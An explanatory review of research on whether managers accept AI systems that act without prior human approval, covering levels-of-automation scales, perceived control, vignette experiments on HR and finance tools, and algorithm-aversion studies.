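# Perceived control and managers' acceptance of AI decisions made without prior human approval

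## What does it mean for an AI system to decide without prior human control?

In business, artificial intelligence (AI) usually means software that learns from data and can then make predictions or decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey on attitudes to automated decisions, gave respondents a similar definition and asked them not to think of film robots. Companies use such software to sort job applications, pay suppliers and set prices. Often a person approves or rejects the software's proposals before anything happens. A company can also let the output take effect directly. The AI system then decides, which doesn't imply that it has a mind, only that its output determines what happens unless a person steps in.

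Prior control, or prior approval, means that a person must approve the system's decision before it takes effect. A company that gives this up can still have some control. It can keep a veto, so that decisions take effect by default but a person can stop or reverse them. It can also review decisions after they take effect, for example in an audit.

Managers' acceptance matters because they choose, pay for and supervise AI systems, while many of the effects fall on other people, such as applicants the software rejects, suppliers waiting to be paid and clerks whose jobs become watching a screen. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. They argued that this can lead operators to rely on automation too much or not use it at all. A manager's reluctance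 to accept an AI system may therefore protect people who had no say in the decision, or it may keep out a system that would have treated them better. In experiments, this reluctance grows when AI acts without prior human control. Interpreting these experiments requires a way to describe how far a given system acts alone.

### Who decides and who acts

Researchers who study how people work with machines faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before current AI systems. They usually describe a system by its level of automation, a position on a scale from "the person decides and acts" to "the system decides and acts alone". Endsley and Kiris published a five-level scale of this kind in 1995. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) adapted it for a study of software developers, *You Shall Not Pass!*. Their version follows, with "person" in place of "developer".

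| Level | The person | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | decides and acts | does nothing |
| 2. Decision support | decides and acts | suggests |
| 3. Consensual | decides, and may also act | acts, but only with the person's approval |
| 4. Monitored | can veto | decides and acts |
| 5. Full automation | has little or no part | decides and acts |

Sources disagree about who makes the decision at the consensual level, the middle row. In the 1995 original, as restated in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), the system both decides and acts, and the human concurs. Choudhuri and colleagues credit the decision to the person. The two descriptions amount to the same arrangement in practice, since nothing takes effect until somebody agrees. But a manager who reads "the AI decides and you approve" may well react differently from one who reads "you decide and the AI carries it out".

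Two steps on the scale matter most. Choudhuri and colleagues call the step from level 2 to level 3 the action boundary, where the system goes from only advising to producing or doing the work, subject to approval. The step from level 3 to level 4 is the decision-making boundary, where human approval becomes optional.

Paying supplier invoices is one example. At level 1, a clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, decides whether the company owes the money, and makes the bank transfer. At level 2, the software reads the invoice and suggests what to do, such as holding it because the supplier billed for more boxes than the warehouse received. The clerk can accept or reject the suggestion, and still enters the payment by hand.

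The next boundary is action. At level 3, the software fills in the payment order with the amount, account number and date, and puts it in a queue. It sends no money until the finance manager approves the order.

At level 4, past the decision-making boundary, leaving the queue unopened lets a payment go through instead of blocking it. The software schedules the payment for Thursday and notifies the manager, and the money goes out unless she stops it. At level 5, the software pays with nobody ready to stop it. The manager may learn of the payment from the bank statement, or from an auditor some months later.

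Levels 3 and 4 can look almost identical on a screen, with the same list of suppliers and a button beside each name. But if the manager is too ill or busy to check the list, payments are late at level 3, while at level 4 wrong payments may go through.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) draws the line in the same place on a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The levels above that differ mostly in what the human is told. The computer always reports what it did at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, it ignores the human. The five-level scale groups levels 7 to 10 together as full automation, but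 the differences between them matter for after-the-fact review, because people cannot audit a payment if no record of it reaches them.

Neither scale accounts for the stakes of a decision, so a system that reorders printer paper and one that dismisses employees could both sit at level 5. A consequential decision is one with large or hard-to-reverse effects on people or money, and how hard the effects are to reverse bears directly on how useful a veto is. Choudhuri and colleagues count the ability to override the system afterwards as a veto, whereas the veto on the ten-level scale ends once execution begins. The difference hardly matters for a price on a website, which the company can change back within the hour. But a payment to a fraudster's account is much harder to recover, and an applicant whom the software rejected in March may have taken another job by the time anyone looks at the file.

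### Four functions inside one task

Choudhuri and colleagues chose a scale with a single level per task because it let them compare very different kinds of work, but such a scale combines several things into one number. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that automation can apply to four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each function can have its own level of automation.

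Gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it can be automated to different degrees because they produce different things. Gathering and analysis produce information, which a person may read, doubt or ignore. Selection produces a choice, and implementation changes something in the world, in this case a bank balance. A company can therefore let software do all of the analysis, including fraud scores for thousands of invoices that no clerk ever checks by hand, without giving it access to the bank account. That system is highly automated in analysis and not at all in implementation. The opposite arrangement is older and more familiar. A manager ticks the invoices she wants to pay, and a payment program sends the money. Implementation is fully automatic, yet few people would say that a computer had decided anything.

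*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) examines such combinations for people who control industrial processes. Its functions are monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, which differ slightly from the four above. In "batch processing", the human generates the options and selects one, and the computer implements it. In a "rigid system", the computer generates the options, the human selects one and the computer implements it. In "automated decision making", the human and computer generate options together, but the computer selects one and implements it.

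Their taxonomy also has a level called "decision support", at which the human selects an option and the computer implements it. At the decision support level of the five-level scale, the person implements the decision. Two studies could therefore both report reactions to "decision support" when the computer acted in one and the person acted in the other, so it is worth checking who carried out the decisions in each study.

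The functions also affect each other. A manager who must approve every payment formally controls the selection step. But if software has gathered the documents, dropped the ones it classed as irrelevant and reduced the rest to a green tick, her approval rests on an analysis she did not do and probably cannot redo. Kaber and Endsley count even an operator who accepts or rejects a computer's actions as "out of the loop", meaning removed from direct control of the process. A person's actual influence can therefore differ from the influence the person feels.

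### Perceived control, and what it is not

Psychologists have used the word "control" for so many things that Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 terms in *A Guide to Constructs of Control* to try to organise them. Her framework distinguishes objective control, the influence a person has, from subjective control, the influence they believe they have, and from experiences of control, which arise as people act and see the results. Perceived control is the subjective kind. Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, a guide for health researchers, describe it similarly, as the perception that one's own actions can bring about good outcomes or avoid bad ones.

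Skinner also separates the agents, means and ends of control. In the invoice case, the manager is the agent, stopping or approving a payment is the means, and the end is that the right suppliers get the right amounts. Baken (2003) built a questionnaire on this framework in *The Development of a Multidimensional Sense of Control Index* and explains that a sense of control combines two beliefs. A strategy belief links means to end, such as the belief that stopping doubtful payments keeps the accounts in order. A capacity belief links agent to means, such as the manager's belief that she can stop a doubtful payment. A manager can lose either one. Removing her approval step weakens her capacity belief. If she keeps the step but the system is too opaque for her to tell a doubtful payment from a sound one, she may stop believing that using the step does any good.

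The theory of planned behaviour, Icek Ajzen's account of how beliefs lead to intentions and intentions to actions, uses a narrower concept. Ajzen added perceived behavioural control to explain behaviour that is not wholly up to the person. TheoryHub's *Theory of Planned Behaviour* quotes his 1991 definition of it as "people's perception of the ease or difficulty of performing the behaviour of interest". This belief concerns only the behaviour, while Skinner's framework also covers the outcome. Our finance manager might find it very easy to click "approve" and still doubt that her clicks have any effect on whether the company pays the right people. She would report high control on a questionnaire about how easy it is to approve payments, and low control on one about whether her approval affects the outcome.

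Skinner also lists choice as a potential antecedent of perceived control, so having a choice may lead people to believe they have control, but it is not the same as that belief. Removing prior approval removes a choice, but researchers have to measure whether it also lowers perceived control, and by how much.

A manager's perceived control over an AI system may differ from her actual control. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (2025) describes an experiment in which only some participants could control the unpleasant stimulation they received. Among those with no control, 47.5% nevertheless fell into groups that perceived a medium or rising degree of it, and perceiving control went with milder emotional reactions to the stress. Only eight participants in the controllable condition fell into the group with low perceived control,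 and they probably did have little control, since they had done worse at the task. A laboratory stressor is very different from work in a finance department, but the result makes it plausible that an approval step could comfort a manager without giving her much influence. Conversely, a manager who sets the spending limits for a fully automated system has considerable actual control, though she may not feel it when the system makes a decision.

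Trust is a belief about the system, whereas perceived control is a belief about oneself. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) defines trust in automation as a user's confidence in a system and readiness to rely on it when there is some risk. The paper also describes "untrust", in which a person has some trust in a system but too little to use it. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, trust concerns whether AI can do a task, not whether it should or to what extent. A manager could consider the invoice software more accurate than her own staff and still want to sign off the payments.

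The two still often vary together. Halvachi and colleagues put 324 online participants in a simulated smart home where the automation sometimes undid what the user had just done. These conflicts lowered trust and acceptance more at higher levels of automation. Because the system visibly got in the user's way, the experiment cannot show how people respond to a system that acts alone and works well.

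An accountable worker may have to justify an action to others and will face consequences if they don't accept the justification. Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2022), in *Ripples of Change*, argue that workers remain answerable for results when a new AI system is introduced, which raises their need for control, while delegating to the system lowers the control they perceive. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. It doesn't treat the loss of perceived control as permanent. People may regain a sense of control by changing their tasks or skills, and some may find it in handing work to a system they trust and enjoying the relief. If so, delegation and perceived control need not always conflict.

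### Four ways to measure acceptance

Acceptance is a person's willingness to have an AI system used, and researchers have measured it in several ways. Some ask managers how risky they consider a system, and treat a high rating as low acceptance. Others ask how much money they would invest in it, or whether they would use it themselves. The remaining measure is adoption, or whether a company actually uses the system.

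Willingness to use has the longest theoretical history. In Halvachi and colleagues' summary of the Technology Acceptance Model, a person's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and easy to use it seems. Neither belief concerns control, so a manager could rate a fully automatic invoice system as useful and easy to use and still refuse it.

The measures can also differ from one another. A manager may think a system is risky and still fund it, because risky projects can pay well and the money belongs to the company. She may approve an investment in software for another department that she would not accept in her own. Besides a manager's opinion, adoption depends on factors such as the budget, the lawyers and the company's existing software, and many managers work with systems that head office chose for them. Survey respondents, by contrast, don't bear the consequences of their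 answers. An experiment could therefore find that willingness to invest falls steeply at the decision-making boundary while perceived risk barely changes, and both findings could be correct.

Asking about acceptance is also different from asking about control. Respondents in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* rated, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make decisions ranging from fake news detection to hiring, loans and the release of prisoners. In a separate question, they chose the best way to make each decision from a list of options for human control. Someone might find an AI loan decision quite acceptable and still want a bank employee to have the last word. If a researcher asks managers "would you use this system?" without saying whether human approval is still required, some will answer with level 3 in mind and others with level 5.

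## At what point do managers stop accepting AI decisions?

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by telling managers exactly what an AI system does, then comparing their reactions to different descriptions. *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?* (Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 2,025 participants in total. Earlier research had mostly studied people who use AI systems or are affected by their decisions, and had neglected managers.

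The experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations that respondents judge as if they were real. Lau summarises the set-up for the consultancy The Decision Lab in *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*. Participants in Germany and the UK with management experience read about AI tools that ranged from those that only monitored information to those that implemented decisions by themselves. In Studies 1, 2a and 2b, the tools worked in either human resources (HR) or finance, and participants rated how risky a tool seemed and how willing they would be to invest in it. Study 3 compared HR with marketing and asked about willingness to use the tool. Its participants included chief executives and heads of department.

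### A step or a slope

Managers' acceptance could decline gradually, falling a little with each function the software takes over. They would then accept software that analyses invoices less readily than software that only collects them, and software that proposes payments less readily still. Acceptance could instead drop all at once, when the software no longer needs anyone's approval. In that case, managers would care little how much of the work the software does as long as somebody has to approve the result.

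Gieselmann and colleagues' results suggest that managers' acceptance drops at a threshold rather than gradually. They report that acceptance declines when functionality "crosses a critical boundary" and AI implements decisions without prior human control. Past that point, managers saw more risk and were less willing to invest.

This is the decision-making boundary on the five-level scale, one step past the action boundary. If the finance manager in the invoice example is typical, she accepts software that checks invoices and probably software that fills in payment orders for her to sign, but she becomes wary when the orders no longer need her signature.

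The exact position of the drop in acceptance is less certain than its existence, because it depends on what the tool did at the level just below. If that tool carried out decisions after a manager approved them, the two descriptions differ only in the approval, and the drop is a reaction to losing it. If the tool only recommended decisions, the next level up changes two things at once, since the software starts to act and the manager stops approving. Part of the drop could then be a reaction to the software acting. A clean test needs two descriptions that are identical except for the approval.

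"Without prior control" also covers monitored and fully automated systems, so a drop in acceptance for the whole category doesn't show whether managers would have accepted a system whose decisions they could veto.

Lau calls the decline sharp but gives no figures, and its meaning depends on them. On a seven-point scale, a fall from 6 to 5 would leave most managers in favour, while a fall from 4.5 to 3.5 would turn mild support into mild opposition. A statistically reliable drop could also be small, because the experiments averaged about 500 participants each. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which is conventionally considered a small effect.

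Repetition makes the finding more convincing. Study 3 changed both the business area and the question, and its senior decision-makers reacted much as the other managers had. Still, one team designed all four experiments, using similar material. If the vignettes described the most capable tool in more ominous language than the rest, that problem would affect every study. Gieselmann and colleagues made the data for all four public in February 2025, so other researchers can at least check the analysis.

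### Lower acceptance in human resources

Managers also accepted AI less in HR than in finance or marketing. They saw more risk in the HR tools, were less willing to invest in them and, in Study 3, were less willing to use them.

The two effects seem to combine. According to Lau, acceptance dropped in every business area, including finance, when the AI could act without approval. An HR tool that acts alone has both disadvantages, so it would probably be the least accepted, while a finance or marketing tool that needs approval would be the most accepted.

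The order in the middle is harder to predict. Managers might prefer an HR tool that needs approval to a finance tool that acts alone, or the reverse, depending on which of the two effects is larger. Even if ratings drop in every business area, the drops may differ in size. If managers already rate HR tools low, those ratings have less room to fall, so the drop in HR could look smaller for that reason alone.

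Gieselmann and colleagues suggest that HR tasks may call for empathy, intuition and a feel for context, which managers may not expect of software. HR departments also handle sensitive personal data. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments varied the business area as a whole, so they can't separate the two. Privacy is unlikely to be the full explanation, because marketing departments also hold plenty of personal data, though about customers rather than staff.

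Research on other tasks gives the idea about empathy and intuition some support. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a review in a law journal, describes a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues in which people trusted algorithms over humans for driving directions, data analysis and weather forecasts, but preferred human advice on romantic partners and on writing songs. The more subjective a task seemed, the less they trusted an algorithm with it. The review also gives a hypothetical example that applies directly to HR, in which an algorithm uses performance data to pick two employees for promotion each year. It may measure performance accurately and still miss that one of them would clash with the existing managers, some of whom might leave as a result. An executive who overrules the algorithm for this reason is acting on more than discomfort with software.

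*Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) lists forecasting among the business settings where researchers have found algorithm aversion, and recruiting among those where they have not. This seems to conflict with the lower acceptance of AI in HR than in finance, but both results can be right because they rest on different comparisons. Studies of algorithm aversion compare an algorithm with a human doing the same job, whereas Gieselmann and colleagues compared AI tools across departments. A manager could believe that software sorts applications no worse than a recruiter does, and still consider it a riskier purchase than software that forecasts sales.

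Lau concludes that companies should keep human oversight and introduce AI first in departments where employees have less personally at stake. This follows if the aim is to avoid friction with managers, but the experiments don't show that AI makes better decisions in those departments, because they measured managers' opinions of the tools and not the tools' results.

### How much of a say managers would give a machine

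Earlier research examined the machine's share in a decision instead of its function. Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, found that managers were willing to involve machines but wanted humans to have the larger say. Acceptance rose with the human's share of the weight until the split reached about 70% human and 30% machine, and did not rise further beyond that.

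The curve has a flat part, as Gieselmann and colleagues describe, but beyond it acceptance falls gradually as the machine is given more weight in the decision. The difference may come from the question. Weight can take any value between 0 and 100%, which makes a gradual answer more likely, while a system either needs approval or doesn't.

A 70% weight does not guarantee the human the final say either. Suppose a company scores applicants out of 100 and hires those who reach 50. A manager cautiously approves an applicant with a score of 55, and the machine gives 20. Weighted 70 to 30, the combined score is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 20 = 44.5, so the company rejects someone the manager would have hired. With prior control, her approval would have been enough. Managers who say they would accept a 30% share for the machine may assume they could still overrule it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026)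 found a similar preference among 289 ordinary American adults, who often favoured letting AI do much of the work while people kept oversight or final authority.

A small German-language survey shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of autonomy. Petrat, Yenice and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance of artificial intelligence as organizational leadership*, recruited 74 people through professional networks and university mailing lists. The only requirement was being able to work, so the sample mixed managers with employees, students and a few people without a job. All of them read about three "AI managers": recruitment software that makes hiring decisions and processes applicants' personal data from the internet, a smart screen that helps a manager record and evaluate employees' performance, and a robot that supports a manager in strategy, delegates tasks and votes in meetings.

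Respondents rated how useful and how easy to use each one seemed, the two main beliefs in the Technology Acceptance Model. Usefulness did not differ significantly between the three (p = 0.245, so differences this large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time). Ease of use did, but only between the smart screen and the voting robot. The smart screen had the highest combined score and the robot the lowest.

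The robot differed from the screen in too many ways for this result to show that managers prefer assistance to autonomy. It had a body, it dealt with company strategy, and few people have sat in a meeting with a robot. The recruitment software doesn't fit that reading well either, because it is described as making decisions, yet its scores did not differ significantly from those of either alternative. Nor does the business-area effect show up clearly, since evaluating employees' performance is as much a personnel matter as hiring is, and the tool for it did best. With 74 respondents, some of whom skipped questions, the survey could easily have missed moderate differences. It provides at most weak evidence about autonomy and almost none about approval.

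### Do higher stakes lower acceptance?

HR decisions are often consequential for the person concerned, which could explain part of managers' reluctance to automate them. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of stakes, using real payments, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They asked 143 students at a German university to play a businessperson who offers a service to customers, and to choose whether specialised algorithms or human experts would carry it out. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Each student drew a card to determine whether the service succeeded, and received €4 if it did.

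Choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40, so preferring the experts cost 40 cents. Of the 143 students, 56 (39%) showed this algorithm aversion. It was not a control premium, because no student could keep the decision for themselves.

Each student saw only one of six services, all with the same odds and payments. Before choosing, the students rated the seriousness of the situation from 0 to 10.

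| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving customers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Selecting cooking recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

In the three services with potentially serious consequences, 51% chose the algorithm, compared with 71% in the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people think harder when more depends on the outcome and would therefore choose the option with better odds. Each additional point of seriousness was associated with a fall of about 4 percentage points in the share choosing the algorithm, although the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 7 points). They call this a tragedy because people reject the better option most often where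 failure does the most harm.

Between 22 and 25 students saw each service, so one student's choice moves a percentage in the table by about 4 points. This makes the comparison between the two groups of three services more reliable than the ranking of individual services. Filiz and colleagues also tried the nine other ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three, for instance by how familiar the tasks were, and none produced a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Grouping the services by seriousness therefore explains the choices better than the other groupings they tested.

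The dating service complicates the idea that people reject algorithms for subjective tasks. Three-quarters of the students who saw it chose the algorithm, almost the same share as for weather forecasts. Students chose the algorithm least often for criminal case files, where a mistake can send someone to prison. Hiring has something in common with both dating and criminal cases, since it involves judging people and can change the course of a life. If the stakes matter more than the subjectivity, managers might be comfortable with AI for HR tasks such as assigning desks or suggesting training courses, but uneasy about AI that dismisses people.

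Earlier studies disagree about whether the stakes of a decision affect algorithm aversion, as Filiz and colleagues acknowledge. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that distrust of algorithms varied with the context of the decision. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's error would hurt someone, such as a person wrongly refused a job or a loan, and found no effect on algorithm aversion. Neither study paid participants according to how well they did, which may partly explain why the results differ.

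Stakes can have another effect when the person makes the decision and AI only advises. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They worked first alone and then with AI recommendations, which were right for 28 of the 40 pictures. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose £1.50 if their accuracy fell below 75%.

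The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with AI support but was no more accurate. These participants made more errors on the pictures that the AI had got wrong, and among them longer deliberation was associated with more deference to incorrect advice. They did not report more trust in the AI. The experiment may have changed the felt stakes less than intended, though, because both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. The two experiments also gave participants different choices, since Filiz and colleagues' students could refuse to use the algorithm, while Johnson's participants received the AI's advice whether they wanted it or not. The same manager could insist on approving a consequential decision and then lean heavily on the AI's recommendation when she does.

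None of these experiments varied the stakes and the approval step together, so it is only a reasonable guess that acceptance drops more at the decision-making boundary for a dismissal than for a stationery order. Filiz and colleagues measured how serious the consequences seemed but not whether anyone could undo them, which may also matter to managers.

### From vignettes to real purchases

Vignette experiments can isolate the effect of prior approval better than records of what companies buy. Companies that run AI without prior approval may differ from others in size, technical skill or how much their managers like software, and a comparison of purchases would mix these differences up with the effect of approval. In a vignette experiment, the researcher changes only whether the tool is described as needing prior approval, so if ratings fall when it doesn't, that change caused the fall.

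But a short vignette leaves out much of what a buyer would ask about, such as the error rate, the price, whether the company can recover a wrong payment, and who takes the blame for it. Respondents have to fill these gaps with their own assumptions, which may differ depending on the tool described. A manager who reads that software implements decisions without approval might also assume that it makes more mistakes or that the lawyers will object. Neither perceived risk nor willingness to invest measures perceived control, so the drop alone can't show that managers were reacting to a loss of control.

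Respondents also lose no money whichever answer they give. In practice, keeping human approval could mean paying a clerk for another year, and giving it up could mean a fraudulent transfer, so the bias could go either way. Filiz and colleagues' experiment provides some reassurance that the reluctance is real, because the students who preferred human experts gave up money to have them. But they gave up only 40 cents, so the experiment can't show how many managers would pay an approvals clerk's salary.

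How researchers set up the choice can also change the result. In the standard test of algorithm aversion, people first make a forecast themselves and then decide whether to replace it with an algorithm's. Kotzian and colleagues argue that this test partly measures people's attachment to their own work. In their two experiments, practitioners instead received two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and used them to make a forecast for a superior. Kotzian and colleagues found very limited algorithm aversion with this set-up.

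Gieselmann and colleagues' participants judged tools they had only read about, so they probably felt less attached to their own work than they would in a company. A manager who has approved every large payment for ten years has much more to give up, so the vignettes may understate how strongly managers like her would resist a real proposal.

Managers' stated intentions can also shift easily. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, an experiment with 2,000 managers in the US and the UK, some respondents watched a video about AI's potential to displace workers. The video lowered their intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average manager to about the 31st to 34th percentile of the comparison group. A sales demonstration, a colleague's bad experience or a competitor's success could presumably shift managers' answers too. Gieselmann and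 colleagues expect that experience with AI may change what managers accept, and their participants answered before February 2025.

Finally, a company rarely faces the all-or-nothing choice that a vignette describes. It can buy a system that needs approval for every payment and later require approval only for large ones. The finance manager might cross the decision-making boundary for invoices under €500 without thinking of it as a decision about AI. An experiment that presents the boundary as a single step can show that managers dislike crossing it, but may overestimate how often they would notice doing so.

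## Does the loss of perceived control explain the drop?

Once the invoice software no longer needs the finance manager's signature, she can't stop a wrong payment before it leaves the bank. The obvious explanation for her lower acceptance is that removing prior approval makes her feel less in control, which makes the software seem riskier and so makes her less willing to invest in it. She might also reject software she considers safe, simply because she wants to make the decision herself.

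The experiments by Gieselmann and colleagues cover the lack of prior approval and managers' acceptance, but neither their abstract nor Lau's summary lists a rating of perceived control, so it is an inference that a loss of perceived control links the two. In her dissertation, *Towards a Better Understanding of Information Disclosure in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Gieselmann leaves the cause open and calls for research into why such negative reactions arise.

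The dissertation also suggests a rival explanation, that managers may be reacting to how capable the software seems as well as to losing control. People were more willing to share personal information with a conversational AI if they thought it had intellectual skills. But if they also thought it had "meta-cognitive heuristics", roughly the ability to reflect on its own thinking, they worried more about privacy, and those who didn't use such systems became less willing to share. Losing an approval step can't explain this, because the people in these studies never had one. Gieselmann treats the managers' reaction as another case of AI capabilities crossing a critical boundary.

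No experiment with managers appears to have both removed prior approval and measured perceived control. A student thesis, *Perceived Control as a Mediator in AI Adoption* (2025), measured perceived control in a survey of 101 people about an AI finance tool for consumers. Perceived control was a mediator between the tool's complexity and its adoption. People who found the tool complex felt less in control of it, and those who felt less in control were less inclined to adopt it. But people who feel in control of a finance tool may also know more about finance, and a survey can't easily separate the effects of the two.

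A further difficulty is that managers can want control for different reasons. Suppose the software handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets ten wrong, and a manager believes she would catch six of the ten. She then expects four wrong payments with prior approval and ten without it. She may well feel she has lost control, but the six extra mistakes are enough to explain why she likes the software less. Another manager might want to approve payments even if her checks caught nothing, because she wants to decide for herself. More accurate software would win over the first manager but not the second.

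### Perceived control in a financial reporting experiment

The closest experiment measured perceived control in experienced managers, but it studied a different kind of autonomy. *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy on Managers’ Ability* recruited 146 people with management experience, nearly six years on average, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played a division manager at a fictional company who hoped for a promotion after a disappointing year. The manager estimated three future costs: customers' unpaid bills, stock that would become obsolete, and warranty repairs. Lower estimates would raise this year's profit and help the manager reach the target.

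The case materials suggested that honest estimates should go up because sales were weak. An external auditor could reject the estimates and report whoever was responsible, and that person might then lose their job. The researchers called low estimates "aggressive".

An assistant gathered information to support the estimates. For half the managers this was Bob, a senior accountant, and for the other half it was B.O.B., a computer system using machine learning. Some managers read that the assistant always followed instructions and worked predictably. The others read that it often departed from instructions but still worked towards the estimate the manager wanted. The researchers called the second type "more autonomous".

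In this experiment, autonomy meant departing from instructions, not acting without approval. The assistant only gathered and analysed information, and every manager set the estimates personally. This is very different from an assistant paying suppliers by itself.

| Assistant | Perceived control (1 to 7) | Average total cut in cost estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human, follows instructions | 5.93 | about $43,000 |
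| Human, departs from instructions | 4.31 | about $91,000 |
| Software, follows instructions | 6.50 | about $22,000 |
| Software, departs from instructions | 3.74 | about $45,000 |

Managers scored highest on perceived control with the obedient software and lowest with the disobedient software. These scores are weak evidence that autonomy lowers perceived control, or that it does so more for software than for people, because the researchers measured control by asking whether managers expected Bob "to always follow orders" and to "always follow instructions". The managers had just read whether he did, so their answers show little more than that they remembered the description. Neither question covers the belief that one's own actions affect the outcome, which is central to Skinner's framework.

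Managers cut their estimates more when the assistant was more autonomous, and more when it was human, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.070 and p = 0.088). The researchers then tested whether autonomy reduced managers' sense of control over the assistant, making it easier for them to blame the assistant and so leading them to report more aggressively.

For the human assistant, the statistics fit this sequence. Managers with the obedient Bob scored 1.63 points higher on perceived control than those with the autonomous Bob. Each extra point of control went with a 0.355-point fall in their readiness to shift blame, and each extra point of that readiness went with a 1.04-point rise in aggressive reporting. The indirect effect is therefore 1.63 × (−0.355) × 1.04, or about −0.60 (p = 0.015). One point on the reporting scale equals $20,000, so the sequence accounts for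 about $12,000, a quarter of the reporting gap between the two versions of Bob.

For the software, the same multiplication gives 2.80 × (−0.114) × (−0.091), or about 0.03 (p = 0.622). That is about $600, in the opposite direction from the drop. Autonomy had a larger effect on perceived control than it did with the human assistant, but perceived control had no detectable effect on blame or on the estimates. The abstract presents the mediation as a general result, although it held only for the human assistant and not for the software, which is the case relevant to AI.

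These results don't prove that perceived control matters with people but not with software. Only 73 managers worked with each kind of assistant. The link from control to blame did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.232), and the link from blame to reporting was borderline (p = 0.081). Perceived control may have no effect with software, or its effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

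The researchers also didn't measure acceptance. They assigned the assistants, so managers couldn't refuse one. Where perceived control seemed to matter, having less of it made managers bolder, perhaps because they could blame Bob if the auditor objected. A manager who wants to share the blame might even welcome a system she doesn't control.

Even the result for the human assistant is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed perceived control directly would provide. The researchers assigned autonomy at random, so the four groups of managers should have been alike in other respects. But they did not randomly assign perceived control, which may also depend on a manager's personality. A manager might accept blame readily, estimate costs prudently and expect subordinates to follow orders, all because she is cautious. Perceived control would then correlate with prudent reporting, even if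 giving her more control would not change how she reports.

The order could also be reversed, with a manager choosing a bold estimate and then persuading herself that she could not control Bob. Autonomy may also change something besides control, such as how many mistakes the manager expects, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect of those expectations to control. Researchers can address these problems by making some managers feel more in control than others while keeping everything else about the system the same.

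### Trading control for better results

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, varied who had the final say. In the first of three experiments, 211 adults in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. They read about a human expert and an algorithm, then rated which they would choose from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

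The expert and the algorithm each either gave advice or made the decision. With advice, the participant could allow or refuse the transfer of money. Otherwise, the money left the participant's bank account automatically, and the participant could not influence the choice. This difference is very close to the one between an invoice system that needs approval and one that is fully automated. The expert and the algorithm also each promised a return of either 3% or 21%. The combinations made 16 versions, and each participant saw one.

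The second experiment used the same choices with real money. The third replaced investing with a dating service, where the expert or algorithm picked a partner with a match accuracy of 75% or 95%. These two experiments had 210 participants each, so the three samples add up to 631, although the abstract gives a total of 841. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' choices each factor accounted for.

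| Experiment | Final say over algorithm | Final say over expert | Better results from algorithm | Better results from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 1.4% | 2.0% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 24.8% | 21.4% |
| Imagined dating service | 14.8% | 13.3% | 10.1% | 7.5% |

In the imagined investment, people preferred whichever option left them the final say, but they cared much more about returns. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average choice 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving participants the final say over it moved the choice only 0.5 points. In the dating experiment, the final say moved the choice more than higher accuracy did, by 1.7 points against 1.3.

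These effects can be used to estimate how participants would choose if the option with better results gave them less control. If an algorithm decides alone and returns 21%, while an expert leaves the final decision to the participant and returns 3%, adding up the average effects gives a score of about 5.5. The midpoint is 4, so participants would clearly favour the algorithm. For dating, an algorithm that decides alone with 95% accuracy scores between 3 and 3.5 against a human who asks first and is 75% accurate, so participants would lean towards the less accurate human.

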